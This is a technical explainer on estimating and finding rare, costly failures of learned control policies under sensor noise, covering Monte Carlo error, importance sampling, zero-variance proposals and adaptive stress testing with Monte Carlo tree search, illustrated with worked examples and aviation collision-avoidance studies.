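# Tree search for finding and estimating rare costly failures of a learned policy under observation noise

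## What is being measured, and why do ordinary test runs miss it?

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Many robots and vehicles now use learned policies, usually neural networks trained in simulation, instead of rules written by hand. These networks act on sensor readings, which contain errors. The errors are almost always harmless, but once in many thousands of runs, an unlucky sequence of them can make an otherwise reliable policy cause a collision or a fall.

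Before releasing the policy, testers want to know what its rare, costly failures look like and how often they will occur in normal operation. Finding a failure is a search problem. Tree search, a family of planning methods best known for playing chess and Go, suits this problem because a sequence of observation errors has the same form as a sequence of moves. Estimating how often failures occur is a statistical problem, and a method that is excellent at finding them may still give no usable estimate of their frequency.

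### One run, step by step

Suppose a learned policy drives a car that follows another vehicle. At time step t, the true state sₜ is the positions and speeds of the two cars. The policy sees only an observation oₜ, which in the simplest case is sₜ plus a random error xₜ, the observation noise. From oₜ the policy chooses an action aₜ, such as a braking force. The true state then changes to sₜ₊₁ according to the physics, and the step adds to a running cost. The noise affects the true state only through the policy's actions. If the gap is 9 metres but the reading is 12, the error does damage only by making the policy brake too late. A trajectory τ is the full record of a run's states, observations, actions and noise values. Its total cost is C(τ), and the run is a failure if C(τ) exceeds a stated threshold γ.

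Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested the ground-collision avoidance system of a simulated F-16 fighter, which rolls the wings level and then pulls the nose up. They added noise to the orientation and angular velocity that the system observes, six numbers at each of 200 time steps. In the collisions, the error in the observed roll angle was larger just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre. So the timing of an error matters as well as its size. The controller in that study is hand-written, but the same set-up applies to a learned policy.

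In normal operation the noise follows a probability distribution p, called the nominal distribution. Testers derive p from recorded sensor data or expert judgement, and every failure rate they report depends on it. If p gives too little weight to large errors, the estimated rate will be too low, no matter how many tests they run. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of a driving planner with noise on the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, bases p on a safety requirement instead of a particular sensor. The reasoning is that a sensor that meets the requirement will make errors no larger than those under p, so the car should be at least as safe on the road as in the simulation. This holds only if smaller errors are never worse for the policy than larger ones, which training does not guarantee.

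The policy no longer changes during testing because training is over. If the tester also fixes the starting state and surroundings, the system is deterministic, so each noise sequence x = (x₁, x₂, …) produces one trajectory. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) bases its definitions on this mapping from disturbances to trajectories. On the road, x is random. In a simulator, the tester can draw x from p, draw it from another distribution, or choose it deliberately, and a run takes about the same amount of computation each way. For the F-16, x has 6 × 200 = 1,200 components, far too many to try every combination.

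Some randomness may remain outside x. Many policies sample their actions from a distribution, and other road users or gusts of wind may vary from run to run, so the same noise sequence can end in failure on some runs and not on others. If the simulator exposes its random seed, the tester can add these draws to x. If it doesn't, the tester can use the notation of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), in which x is what the tester controls and Z is everything else, which the tester can neither see nor set. Each x then has its own failure probability between 0 and 1. In that paper's experiments, x was the starting pose of a simulated humanoid or the shape of a race track rather than sensor noise.

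### Four quantities that can disagree

Testers use "safety" to mean at least four different things, and the safest policy by one measure may not be the safest by another.

The failure probability, μ, is the chance that C(τ) exceeds γ when the noise follows p. The expected cost is the average of C(τ) under the same distribution. The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* treats both as the mean of a score given to each trajectory. The score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise when estimating μ, and C(τ) when estimating the expected cost.

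The most likely failure is the trajectory produced by the noise sequence with the highest p(x) among all those that lead to failure. The worst case within a bound is the highest cost that noise can cause while every error stays below some fixed size. This measure ignores p, so a sequence that will never occur in practice counts as much as a common one. Uesato and colleagues observe that most research on adversarial inputs to image classifiers uses a bound of this type. They instead test only on situations from the distribution on which the agent trained.

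An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. Two braking policies, A and B, use the same sensor. A fails on exactly one noise sequence, in which a single reading at the critical moment places the car ahead 3 metres too far away. That sequence has probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the crash costs 100 units. B handles that sequence but fails on 100 others, each containing several consecutive 1-metre errors in the same direction. Each of these sequences has probability 10⁻⁶ and ends in a bump that costs 10 units. All other runs cost nothing.

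| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | A |
| Expected cost per run | 0.004 | 0.001 | B |
| Probability of the most likely failure | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | B |
| Worst cost, errors up to 2 metres | 0 | 10 | A |
| Worst cost, errors up to 4 metres | 100 | 10 | B |

B fails two and a half times as often as A, but its most likely failure is forty times less likely than A's, because B has many failures, each of them improbable. The worst-case comparison reverses when the bound passes 3 metres, and the problem does not determine where to set the bound. When the noise is continuous, p(x) is a density, not a probability, so its value for the most likely failure changes with the units of measurement and the number of time steps.

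The two averages give the same ranking when every failure costs the same and ordinary runs cost almost nothing, because the expected cost is then μ times a constant. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. That company is better off not driving its car if the failure probability is above 10⁻⁸ per mile.

Corso and colleagues also list a more modest task, falsification, which means finding any single failure. For policy B, a falsifier could stop after finding the first of the hundred sequences, which accounts for one per cent of the failure probability, and give no sign that the other ninety-nine exist. Delecki and colleagues note this drawback of falsification methods, which tend to converge on one failure, often the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

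### The price of counting

Plain Monte Carlo is the obvious way to estimate μ. Run the system N times with noise from p, count the failures and divide by N. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/N, the standard result that *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) takes as its starting point. The square root of the variance, divided by μ, is the relative standard error:

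√((1 − μ) / (μN))

Only relative error is useful for judging an estimate of μ. If μ is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by just 0.000001, but it is worthless because its relative error is 100%. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, counts an estimate as good only if its error is a small fraction of the true value, which rules out an estimate of zero.

For rare failures, 1 − μ is practically 1, so the formula simplifies to 1/√(μN), where μN is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures in the sample, and runs without a failure add almost nothing. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and four give 50%. At μ = 10⁻⁶, collecting a hundred failures takes 10⁸ runs, or more than three years on a single processor at one second per run. Runs without a failure also take the longest, because they continue to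 the last time step.

Robot policies in 2026 already fail rarely enough for this to be a problem. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained walking policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, on simulated ground with bumps and hollows. The disturbance was terrain rather than sensor noise, but the same formula applies. The policy failed at a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, or once in roughly 2,800 runs. Estimating that rate with a 10% error would take about 280,000 ordinary runs, so the paper used a weighted estimator instead. Adding a specialist policy that takes over in risky situations lowered the failure rate to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which raised the average number of ordinary runs per failure to about 6,800, and any further improvement would raise it again.

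Delecki and colleagues measured the error directly by running ten batches of 50,000 plain Monte Carlo runs and comparing the estimates with a reference value from ten million runs. For the F-16, the reference value is 6.59 × 10⁻⁵, so a batch should contain about three failures. The estimates were off by 74% on average. Their other problem with observation noise is a car at a crosswalk, where both the pedestrian's movement and the car's perception of it are uncertain. There μ is 5.90 × 10⁻⁵, and the average error was 28%. The formula gives a standard error between 55% and 60% for both problems. Ten batches with about three failures each are too few to estimate the size of the error accurately.

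The expected cost is no easier to estimate than the failure probability. If every failure costs the same and other runs cost nothing, the two estimates have the same relative error. If the costliest failures are also the rarest, the expected cost is harder to estimate, because failures that never occurred in the test may account for most of it.

### What a clean record proves

Many tests of a reliable policy end without a single failure. When the failure probability is μ, N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − μ)ᴺ, which for small μ is close to e raised to the power −μN. A tester who makes 1/μ runs, enough for one failure on average, still sees none 37% of the time. With 2/μ runs the figure is 14%. (Uesato and colleagues give more than 50% for that case, a slip that contradicts their own formula.)

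The same expression also bounds μ from above. Setting (1 − μ)ᴺ equal to 0.05 and solving for μ gives approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After N clean runs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for any N above 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. A thousand clean runs are compatible with a policy that fails three times in a thousand, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ requires about three million clean runs.

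For cars on real roads, the rule requires a nearly prohibitive amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. According to the trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the RAND researchers calculated that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a failure, which matches the 3/N rule. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle doesn't change during testing. If the developer retrains the policy halfway through, the earlier miles no longer count towards the bound for the new policy unless there is some argument that the two behave alike.

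A clean test record is just as little help in choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues tested a humanoid controlled by a learned policy whose only task was to stay upright. In the median case, it fell once in 110,000 episodes. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a tester would need more episodes than that to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. They then compared 50 versions of the policy from different stages of training. In plain testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so a tester would have had to pick among those 36 at random. A much longer measurement, with 160,000 runs per version and 231 days of processor time in total, showed large differences among the versions, and the latest was not the safest.

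Almost all of that computing time went into runs without a failure, because the starting poses came from the nominal distribution, which seldom produces one. A simulator can also draw starting poses from other distributions. One way to reduce the variance is to sample from an altered distribution and correct the estimate for the change. According to the summary of the theory in *Safe Start*, variance-reduction methods aim for a number of runs that grows only with the logarithm of 1/μ, whereas plain counting needs a number proportional to 1/μ.

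## What would the best possible sampling distribution be?

If the tester draws the noise from an altered distribution, the share of failing runs no longer estimates μ. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run. The same mathematics determines which altered distribution is best to draw from.

For example, a policy takes three readings, each with an independent 0.01 chance of a glitch, and fails as soon as two glitches come in a row. The policy can fail in two ways. Either readings 1 and 2 both glitch, with probability 0.01² = 10⁻⁴, or reading 1 is clean and readings 2 and 3 glitch, with probability 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.99 × 10⁻⁴. The failure probability is their sum, 1.99 × 10⁻⁴, or about one run in 5,000.

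### The weight

Write F(τ) for the failure score, 1 or 0, so that μ is the sum of p(τ)F(τ) over all trajectories, or an integral if the noise is continuous. Now let q be a proposal, meaning the altered distribution from which the tester actually draws. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(τ) changes nothing:

μ = Σ p(τ) F(τ) = Σ q(τ) · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · F(τ)

The right-hand side is an average under q, so the tester can draw N trajectories from q and compute

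μ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(τᵢ) F(τᵢ), with w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

The ratio w is the importance weight. A failing trajectory that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p. Harmless trajectories can have zero probability under q, since they add zero to the sum. For the expected cost, C(τ) replaces F(τ), and q must cover every trajectory with nonzero cost.

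Suppose the tester raises the glitch probability to 0.5 at every reading. The first route now has probability 0.25 and weight (0.01/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁴. The second has probability 0.125 and weight (0.99/0.5) × (0.01/0.5)² = 7.92 × 10⁻⁴. The average is 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.125 × 7.92 × 10⁻⁴, which is again 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. More than a third of the runs now fail, and a relative standard error of 10% takes about 200 runs, compared with about 500,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

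### Why the policy can stay a black box

For a real system, p(τ) looks impossible to compute. It is the probability of an entire run, including the physics and any random choices by the policy, and a simulator usually produces samples of these without their probabilities. Delecki and colleagues show why the tester doesn't need them. The probability of a trajectory is a product with one group of factors for each time step:

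p(τ) = p(s₁) · ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) · p(oₜ | sₜ, xₜ) · π(aₜ | oₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The factors after p(s₁) are the probabilities of the noise, of the observation given the state and the noise, of the policy's action given the observation, and of the next state. If the tester alters only the noise, q(τ) is the same product with q(xₜ | sₜ) in place of p(xₜ | sₜ). Everything else appears in both and cancels:

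w(τ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

At each step the tester needs only the density of the drawn noise under p and under q, so the policy can be a neural network of any size or a supplier's program that the tester can't inspect. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the same cancellation to remove the simulator's transition probabilities. The cancellation works only because the policy and the physics are identical under p and q, so a tester who also makes the road more slippery has to put the ratio for road friction back into the weight.

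The proposal can depend on things the policy never observes, such as the true state or the whole history h of the run so far. In the car-following example, the tester could leave the noise distribution unchanged until the gap is short, then make large errors more likely. The weight is still correct because the tester can compute the density of each draw.

### A proposal with no variance

The estimate varies because w(τ)F(τ) varies from run to run. If it were the same in every run, a single run would give the exact answer. For that to happen, every run has to fail and every failure has to have the same weight. Equal weights mean that q is proportional to p among the failures, and the probabilities must add up to one, which leaves only

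q*(τ) = p(τ) F(τ) / μ

Every trajectory drawn from q* has the same weight, p(τ)/q*(τ) = μ, so the estimate has zero variance. This proposal is the nominal distribution restricted to failures, so it never samples harmless runs and keeps the relative probabilities of different failures the same as in normal operation.

But q* contains μ, the number the tester wants to find, which makes the result "somewhat useless" in itself, according to *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019). Drawing from q* also requires knowing which trajectories fail. In practice, q* is useful as a target to approximate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), for instance, fits a proposal to an ideal distribution of this kind to measure rare errors of language models.

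The ideal proposal for estimating the expected cost is proportional to p(τ)C(τ), which makes w(τ)C(τ) equal to the expected cost in every run. This requires costs that are never negative. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) treats this case. If some runs have a negative cost, for example because success earns a reward, the weighted cost takes both signs and cannot be constant. The best proposal is then proportional to p(τ)|C(τ)|, and some variance remains.

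The ideal sampling distribution for estimating the failure probability μ can differ greatly from the ideal one for estimating the expected cost. Suppose that the first route to failure in the three-reading example costs 9 units and the second costs 1. The first route then makes up about 50% of the runs under the ideal distribution for μ and about 90% under the ideal distribution for the expected cost. A single run from the latter gives the exact expected cost, but its estimate of μ is 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ nine times out of ten and 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ otherwise. If harmless runs also cost a little, an estimate of the expected cost from the ideal distribution for μ omits their contribution, because that distribution never produces them.

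### Choosing the noise one step at a time

In a long simulation, a sampler has to choose the noise at each step using only the history. The ideal proposal can be written as a sequence of such choices.

Let V(h) be the probability that the run ends in failure, given the history h and nominal noise from then on. At the start V is μ, and once the policy has failed it is 1. Write (h, x) for the history after adding the noise value x. Averaging over the next noise value gives

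V(h) = Σₓ p(x | h) V(h, x)

Sampling from q* means sampling nominal noise on the condition that the run fails, so the ideal probability of x is its probability given both the history and the eventual failure. By Bayes' rule this is

q*(x | h) = p(x | h) · V(h, x) / V(h)

The sampler multiplies the probability of each noise value by the factor by which that value changes the chance of failure. The weight for that step is p/q* = V(h)/V(h, x). The denominator of each weight is the numerator of the next, so when the weights are multiplied over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave V at the start divided by V at the end, which is μ/1 = μ.

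For the three readings, V is easy to compute by working backwards:

| Readings so far | V | Ideal probability that the next reading glitches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5025 |
| Glitch | 0.01 | 1 |
| Clean | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Clean, glitch | 0.01 | 1 |

The first entry in the last column is 0.01 × 0.01 / (1.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.5025. A glitch at reading 1 multiplies the chance of failure by about 50, so its sampling probability rises from 0.01 by the same factor. After reading 1, the sampler always draws a glitch, because a clean reading would make failure impossible. The weight of the first route is (0.01/0.5025) × (0.01/1) = 1.99 × 10⁻⁴, and the weight of the second is (0.99/0.4975) × (0.01/1) × (0.01/1) = 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. Both weights equal the failure probability, so one run by either route gives the exact answer.

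Corso and colleagues (2022) write the rule in reinforcement learning notation and state two assumptions: the score is given only at the end of the run, and each disturbance leads to a single next state. The tester can satisfy the first by including the running total of the score in the state. The second fails when some of the randomness is outside the tester's control.

If the cost builds up during the run, another version of the best distribution ignores the cost already accumulated. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (2018) makes each step's probability proportional to its nominal probability times the sum of the immediate cost and the expected cost still to come. The estimator then multiplies each part of the cost only by the weight up to its own step, and the total is again the same in every run.

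### Why this calls for looking ahead

The step-by-step rule replaces one unknown number, μ, with an unknown function, V, which is easier to approximate usefully. The rule depends only on the relative values of V for the possible next readings. If every value were too high by a factor of ten, dividing by their weighted sum would remove the error. V also grows along the way to a failure. At the start of the three-reading example, a simulation fails once in 5,000 runs, but after one glitch it fails once in 100. A tester can therefore learn about V much faster by restarting the simulator from promising histories than by always starting from the beginning. Tree search looks ahead in this way, but a chess program looks for the best continuation, whereas V is an average over all of them.

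Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, show how far a crude estimate can go. They study systems whose components break down and undergo repair, where the whole system fails only if certain combinations are broken at once. They replace V in the rule with an approximation v and rescale:

q(x | h) = p(x | h) v(h, x) / Σₓ′ p(x′ | h) v(h, x′)

To find v, they search the graph of system states for the paths to failure that need the fewest rare events. The search usually covers only a small part of the graph. They prove that as component failures become rarer, the relative error stays bounded or shrinks to zero, whereas under plain Monte Carlo it grows without limit. The method is less effective for systems whose reliability comes from having many spare components. It also needs a known model with listed states, which a driving simulator with a neural network inside does not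 provide.

If the example is extended to four readings, μ rises to 2.98 × 10⁻⁴. We can approximate v as 0.01 raised to the number of further glitches needed, or zero if too few readings remain. This approximation ignores the extra chances to fail in a longer run. Every run still ends in failure, but the weights are now 2.01 × 10⁻⁴ if the first reading glitches and 3.96 × 10⁻⁴ if it is clean. Estimating μ with a 10% error takes about 11 runs, compared with one for the exact v and more than 300,000 for plain Monte Carlo. So v can be wrong by a factor of two without adding many runs, provided that it is never zero where a failure is still possible.

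For autonomous driving, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, estimated the distribution over failures by approximate dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end as in the table. With many vehicles, there are too many possible states for this, so they split a five-vehicle scene into pairs, each with the tested car and one other, and recombined the solutions. The method found more failures than the baselines in both a two-vehicle and a five-vehicle scene, but this does not by itself show that it would estimate the failure rate more accurately.

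### When the tester cannot control everything

The zero-variance result assumes that the noise sequence x completely determines the outcome. If other randomness also affects the outcome, the same x can lead to failure on one run and not on another, so each x has a failure probability f(x). The weighted score is still correct on average, but no choice of q can make it constant.

The best q follows from minimising the average square of the weighted score, since its mean is fixed at μ. F is 0 or 1, so F² = F, and the average square is Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for every q,

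Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) ≥ (Σ p(x) √f(x))²

The two sides are equal exactly when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Uesato and colleagues derive their proposal for the humanoid and the race car in this way. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, prove a version for any score, with the average squared score given x in place of f(x). They also give the remaining variance, which for failures is [(Σ p√f)² − μ²]/N. It is zero only if each x always fails or never does, in which case √f equals f and q(x) is the zero-variance proposal.

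The square root shifts runs towards noise sequences whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose that sequence A has probability 10⁻⁵ and always causes a failure, while sequence B has probability 10⁻³ and causes a failure in 1% of runs. No other sequence is dangerous, so A and B each contribute 10⁻⁵ to μ. A proposal proportional to p·f would divide the runs equally between them. The square-root proposal gives B ten times as many runs as A, because B's outcome varies from run to run and A's is always the same. For a 10% error, the equal division takes about 4,950 runs and the square-root proposal about 2,925. Plain Monte Carlo takes five million, so most of the saving comes from sampling only the dangerous sequences, which both proposals do.

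*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* writes its ideal proposal as p·f, without the root. The two forms agree when each input always produces the same result.

*Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves by induction from the last step that, for decisions made one step at a time, a form of the square-root rule minimises the variance at every step. For failure estimation, the ideal probability of x is proportional to p(x | h)√M(h, x), where M is the average square of the remaining weighted score if all later draws are also ideal. Without outside randomness, M equals V² and this reduces to the earlier rule.

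M depends on how likely each next state is, and *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (2023) treats this as the main obstacle to using the rule. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a substitute that is optimal for the current step if all later steps follow the nominal rule. A tester whose simulator can restart from a chosen state can instead run it many times from there and average the results.

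Where the simulator exposes its random seed, adding the outside randomness to x is better. The 2022 paper by Corso and colleagues cites earlier work showing that the variance falls as the controlled variables gain influence over what happens next. But the proposal then has more variables to get right.

### Meeting a failure quickly is a different aim

A tester who wants only one example of a failure does not need weights. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) starts from the fact that the average number of runs until the first failure is 1 divided by the total probability of failure under q. How q divides that probability among the failures does not affect this average. Any proposal that produces only failures, including the zero-variance proposal, finds one on the first run. In the three-reading example, a proposal that always glitches at readings 1 and 2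 is as fast as the zero-variance proposal, although it never takes the second route.

Since speed alone leaves so many candidates, Cohen adds a second criterion, that the failure found should be as probable as possible under p. His example is a long sequence of independent symbols, each a one with probability 0.8 and otherwise a zero. The rare event happens if the share of ones is at most 60%, or between 97% and 99%. With 100 symbols, any particular sequence with 99 ones is 2⁷⁸ times as probable as any particular sequence with 60. But only 100 sequences have 99 ones, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ have 60, so the sequences with 60 ones are together about 450 times as probable.

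Estimation depends on the total probability of a group of sequences, so the best proposal of the simple kind that Cohen considers produces ones with probability 0.6. Discovery, by his criterion, depends on the probability of the individual sequence, and the best proposal produces ones with probability 0.99. In his simulations, both proposals found the rare event after about two draws. With 5,000 samples, the estimation proposal gave a nearly exact estimate of the event's probability, while the discovery proposal gave one that was far too low because it almost never produced a sequence from the larger group.

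Cohen presents this as a proof of concept, and the sequences are much simpler than a policy's failures, which depend on the state and the order of the errors. He calls the failures that his criterion selects the most representative, but in his example they come from the group with the smaller share of the probability. They are representative only in the sense that they are the most probable single instances of the rare event, so his criterion amounts to a search for the most likely failure.

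When the tester can't control some of the randomness, even the two ideals conflict. With sequences A and B, the fastest way to find a failure is to run A, which fails every time. Under the square-root proposal, ten runs out of eleven use B, and the first failure takes ten runs on average.

Uesato and colleagues treat failure search and risk estimation as separate problems but use the same learned approximation of f for both. To search, they draw a batch of starting conditions from the nominal distribution and run only the one with the highest learned f. To estimate risk, they sample in proportion to p·fᵅ, with an adjustable exponent α because the learned f is not exact. On the humanoid, the search found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, while estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes.

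## How does tree search find a rare costly trajectory?

To do better than random sampling, a search needs a way to tell which of two harmless runs came closer to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) builds this comparison into a framework of the same name (AST), which treats the search for the most likely failure as a sequence of decisions. At each time step, an adversary picks a disturbance, such as an observation error or a gust of wind, and receives a reward. Any algorithm that maximises the total reward can serve as the adversary, and Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

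AST is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents it as a method for ships' control systems, and *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists applications to cars, electric ferries and planning by language models.

### Scoring a run

The adversary receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step. At the end it receives a constant bonus R_E if the run failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance d if it didn't. The miss distance measures how near the run came to a failure. For two aircraft, it is the distance between them at their closest approach. The total score of a run is therefore

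G = Σₜ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R_E, if the run fails

G = Σₜ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d, if it does not

The first term is the log-probability of the whole noise sequence, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. All failing runs get the same bonus, so the highest-scoring one is the one with the most probable noise. (This step only requires the logarithm to be increasing. The paper attributes it to the logarithm's convexity, but the logarithm is concave.) The highest-scoring failing run must also score higher than every harmless run, so R_E + d must exceed any log-probability advantage that a harmless run has over the most likely failure.

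Consider the policy that takes three readings, each a glitch with probability 0.01, and fails if two glitches occur in a row. Let R_E be zero, and let d be 10 for each glitch still missing from a row of two. Three clean readings score 3 log 0.99 − 20 = −20.03, and a glitch followed by two clean readings scores −14.63. Two glitches at the start score −9.21, slightly higher than a clean reading followed by two glitches at −9.22, so the optimum is the most likely failure. But if d is only 4 for each missing glitch, three clean readings score −8.03, and the optimum is a run without a failure.

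The first term also has to be a true log-probability. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, replace it with minus the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The log-density of Gaussian noise falls with the square of that distance. Their reward therefore penalises one error of four standard deviations and four errors of one standard deviation equally, although the four small errors have a joint density about 400 times as high. This biases the search towards a few large errors over many small ones, and the run with the highest reward is not necessarily the most likely failure.

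### One pass through the tree

Each node of the tree is a history h of noise values, and each branch adds a possible next value x. The tree branches only on noise, because the simulator computes the tested policy's response. For every branch, the tree stores N(h, x), the number of passes through it, and Q(h, x), the average score of those passes from that step onwards. N(h) is the number of visits to the node. Each pass has four stages.

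1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

   Q(h, x) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, x))

This rule is called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. The square root is large for branches with few visits, so the search returns to them now and then even if their average is poor. The exploration constant c sets how often it returns.
2. Expansion adds a new node when the search reaches the edge of the tree.
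3. Simulation continues the run to its end with noise from a fixed distribution, usually p.
4. Backup passes the score back up the path and updates the counts and averages.

In the three-reading example, suppose c is 10 and the search has made three passes. One had only clean readings, so the clean branch averages −20.03. The other two began with a glitch and continued with clean readings, so the glitch branch averages −14.63. On the fourth pass, UCT gives the clean branch −20.03 + 10.48 = −9.55 and the glitch branch −14.63 + 7.41 = −7.22, so the search selects the glitch. From there it has tried only a clean reading, so it expands the tree with a second glitch. The policy fails at once, so there is nothing to simulate. In the backup, the new branch receives −4.61, the log-probability of one glitch. The branch above it receives −9.21 for the whole run, which raises its average from −14.63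 to −12.82, and the next pass will start with a glitch again.

The search found a failure on its fourth run, while plain Monte Carlo needs about 5,000. Trying all seven possible runs in any order would also have found it, but a longer noise sequence allows too many runs to try them all.

When a run is long, the failure usually happens during the simulation stage, and the tree doesn't store the noise values from that stage. Lee and colleagues therefore keep a separate record of the best complete run so far. Q can't replace V, the failure probability under nominal noise, because Q averages scores over passes that the search has steered.

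### Noise with infinitely many values

If the noise is continuous, two draws are never the same. A search that drew a new value on every visit would use each branch once and learn nothing about which branches are good. Progressive widening limits the number of children. The search adds a new one only while the node has fewer than

k N(h)ᵃ

children, where k is positive and a lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise it picks an existing child by UCT.

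Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and a to 0.85, which gives the root about 320 children after 2,000 passes, or about six visits per child. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses 10 and 0.3. With those values, a node gains a new child on each of its first 28 or so visits but has only about 130 children after 5,000 visits, an average of 39 visits per child. The second setting gives more reliable averages for fewer values.

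A child with six visits has only two or three children under the first setting. So in a 50-step run, the tree controls only the first few noise values along most paths and the simulation stage supplies the rest, though UCT goes deeper where the scores are good.

Widening can also pick only from the values it has drawn. If new values come from p, very large errors enter the tree as rarely as they occur in normal operation. Policy A in the earlier braking example fails on a single misreading with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, so a search drawing from p would need an average of 25,000 new draws at the critical step to find that misreading. The search is better at finding failures made up of several moderate errors, because it can keep each error it finds and then look for the next. If the tester can set the noise directly, drawing new values from a wider distribution removes this limit, and the log-probability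 in the score still penalizes improbable values.

### When the simulator hides its state

Testers can't read or restore the state of many simulators. The aircraft system that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program with its own internal memory. Their variant of MCTS uses random-number seeds as moves. At each step, the search passes an integer seed to the simulator, which uses it to draw the disturbance from p. The simulator then returns the probability of the draw, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

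The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any node by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. The search can control all the randomness in the simulator as long as the tester can set the seed. But each pass has to start from the beginning, and the numerical order of the seeds is unrelated to the errors they produce. Seed 4,012 may produce a small error and seed 4,013 a huge one, so the search cannot take a promising error and make it slightly larger. Seeds also cause problems when the finished tree is used as a proposal.

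### Two studies from aviation

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The sensors had no noise. The search chose how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The probabilities of these choices came from a statistical model of radar data. Pilots always obeyed, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones.

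With 2,000 passes per encounter, the search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while plain Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time. With 1,000 passes, the search found one in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search found some path to a near collision, not the failure rate. A large ordinary simulation of a later prototype gave a near-collision probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, there may be no path to a near collision, or the search may have missed it.

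The failures the search found were useful to the developers. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and then the same instruction, so they converged without separating vertically. The ACAS X team already knew of this flaw. In other cases, a pilot flew hard against the instruction before obeying it, or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres even rarer in practice than their model implies. Errors in the tails of p therefore also affect which failure appears most likely.

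The same paper also looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators with the same seeds and rewards the search for a failure in one and a wide miss in the other. The search covered 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths for each. Of these paths, 28 ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under its predecessor, TCAS, and 39 ended in one under TCAS but not under ACAS X. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that this agrees with Monte Carlo studies in which ACAS X is safer. But the ten paths from one encounter come from the same search and may be nearly identical, so it is better to count encounters. The 28 paths came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22. Neither encounter count estimates how often such failures happen.

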